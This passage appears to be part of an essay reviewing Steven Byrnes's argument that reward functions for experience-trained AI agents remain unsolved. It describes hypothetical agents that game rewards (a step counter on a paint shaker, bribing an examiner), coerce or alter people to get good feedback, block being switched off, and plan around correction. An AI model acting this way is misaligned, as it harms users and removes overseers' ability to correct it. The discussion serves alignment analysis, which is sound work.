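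Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks the safety plan would fail. A sufficiently capable agent rewarded for the user's fitness could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off, or it could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If its reward depends on a Spanish exam, it could bribe the examiner.

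One answer is that the user would complain, and this feedback would correct the reward. In a podcast, Silver similarly described a system that notices human distress and adjusts its goals. Byrnes replies that this only changes what the agent has an incentive to manipulate. The agent can get more reward by forcing people to give good feedback if the reward includes feedback, or by altering people so that they show more signs of happiness if it includes those.

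He isn't reassured by the second level either. He imagines a reward that weighs a hundred signals, with feedback setting the weights. If every combination of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a situation he calls a 100-dimensional snake pit, then a clever method of choosing among them wouldn't help.

This step depends on the claim that every combination is bad. Byrnes supports the claim with examples and a challenge to readers to write down a reward that he can't find a way to game, but he doesn't prove it. The claim is false for weak agents, since plenty of imperfect rewards work well enough, and Byrnes agrees that designers can keep watching such an agent, switching it off and fixing its reward. He expects this to stop working once agents can foresee a correction and plan around it like any other obstacle, the way someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed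 packs a lunch.

One commenter thought that the examples would sound wrong to AI researchers. While an agent's values are forming, it is too weak to coerce anyone, so it would never get a reward for coercion and wouldn't learn to want it. Byrnes answered that a good learning algorithm can revise what it learned early, as when a chess program learns that losing its queen is bad and later learns when to sacrifice it. The commenter also thought the agent was more likely to end up with some strange goal that happened to fit its past rewards. Byrnes expects an agent that never stops learning to correct most such errors by acting on them and seeing what reward follows, except when the action can't be undone or the agent deliberately avoids trying something. For example, a person might avoid an addictive drug that would be highly rewarding because they don't want to become someone who wants it.

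In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes also expects trouble because designers write reward functions in code, not natural language. Visual reward models weaken this point, because a designer can now write "open the middle drawer" and leave the interpretation to a VLM. But the agent is then optimized against the VLM's interpretation. Byrnes similarly argues that putting learning algorithms inside a reward function changes the form of the gaming without ending it. The robots that opened the upper drawer are a mild example.

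Byrnes argues that today's chatbots mostly seem kind because language models imitate human text and so pick up human tendencies along with human knowledge. A VLM used as a reward model has the same knowledge, but it passes only a score to the agent. An agent that learned mainly from video and trial and error doesn't inherit those tendencies, and whatever it comes to care about has to come from how it was rewarded. Byrnes thinks that a reward function that would make such an agent care about people probably exists, but that nobody has found it yet.
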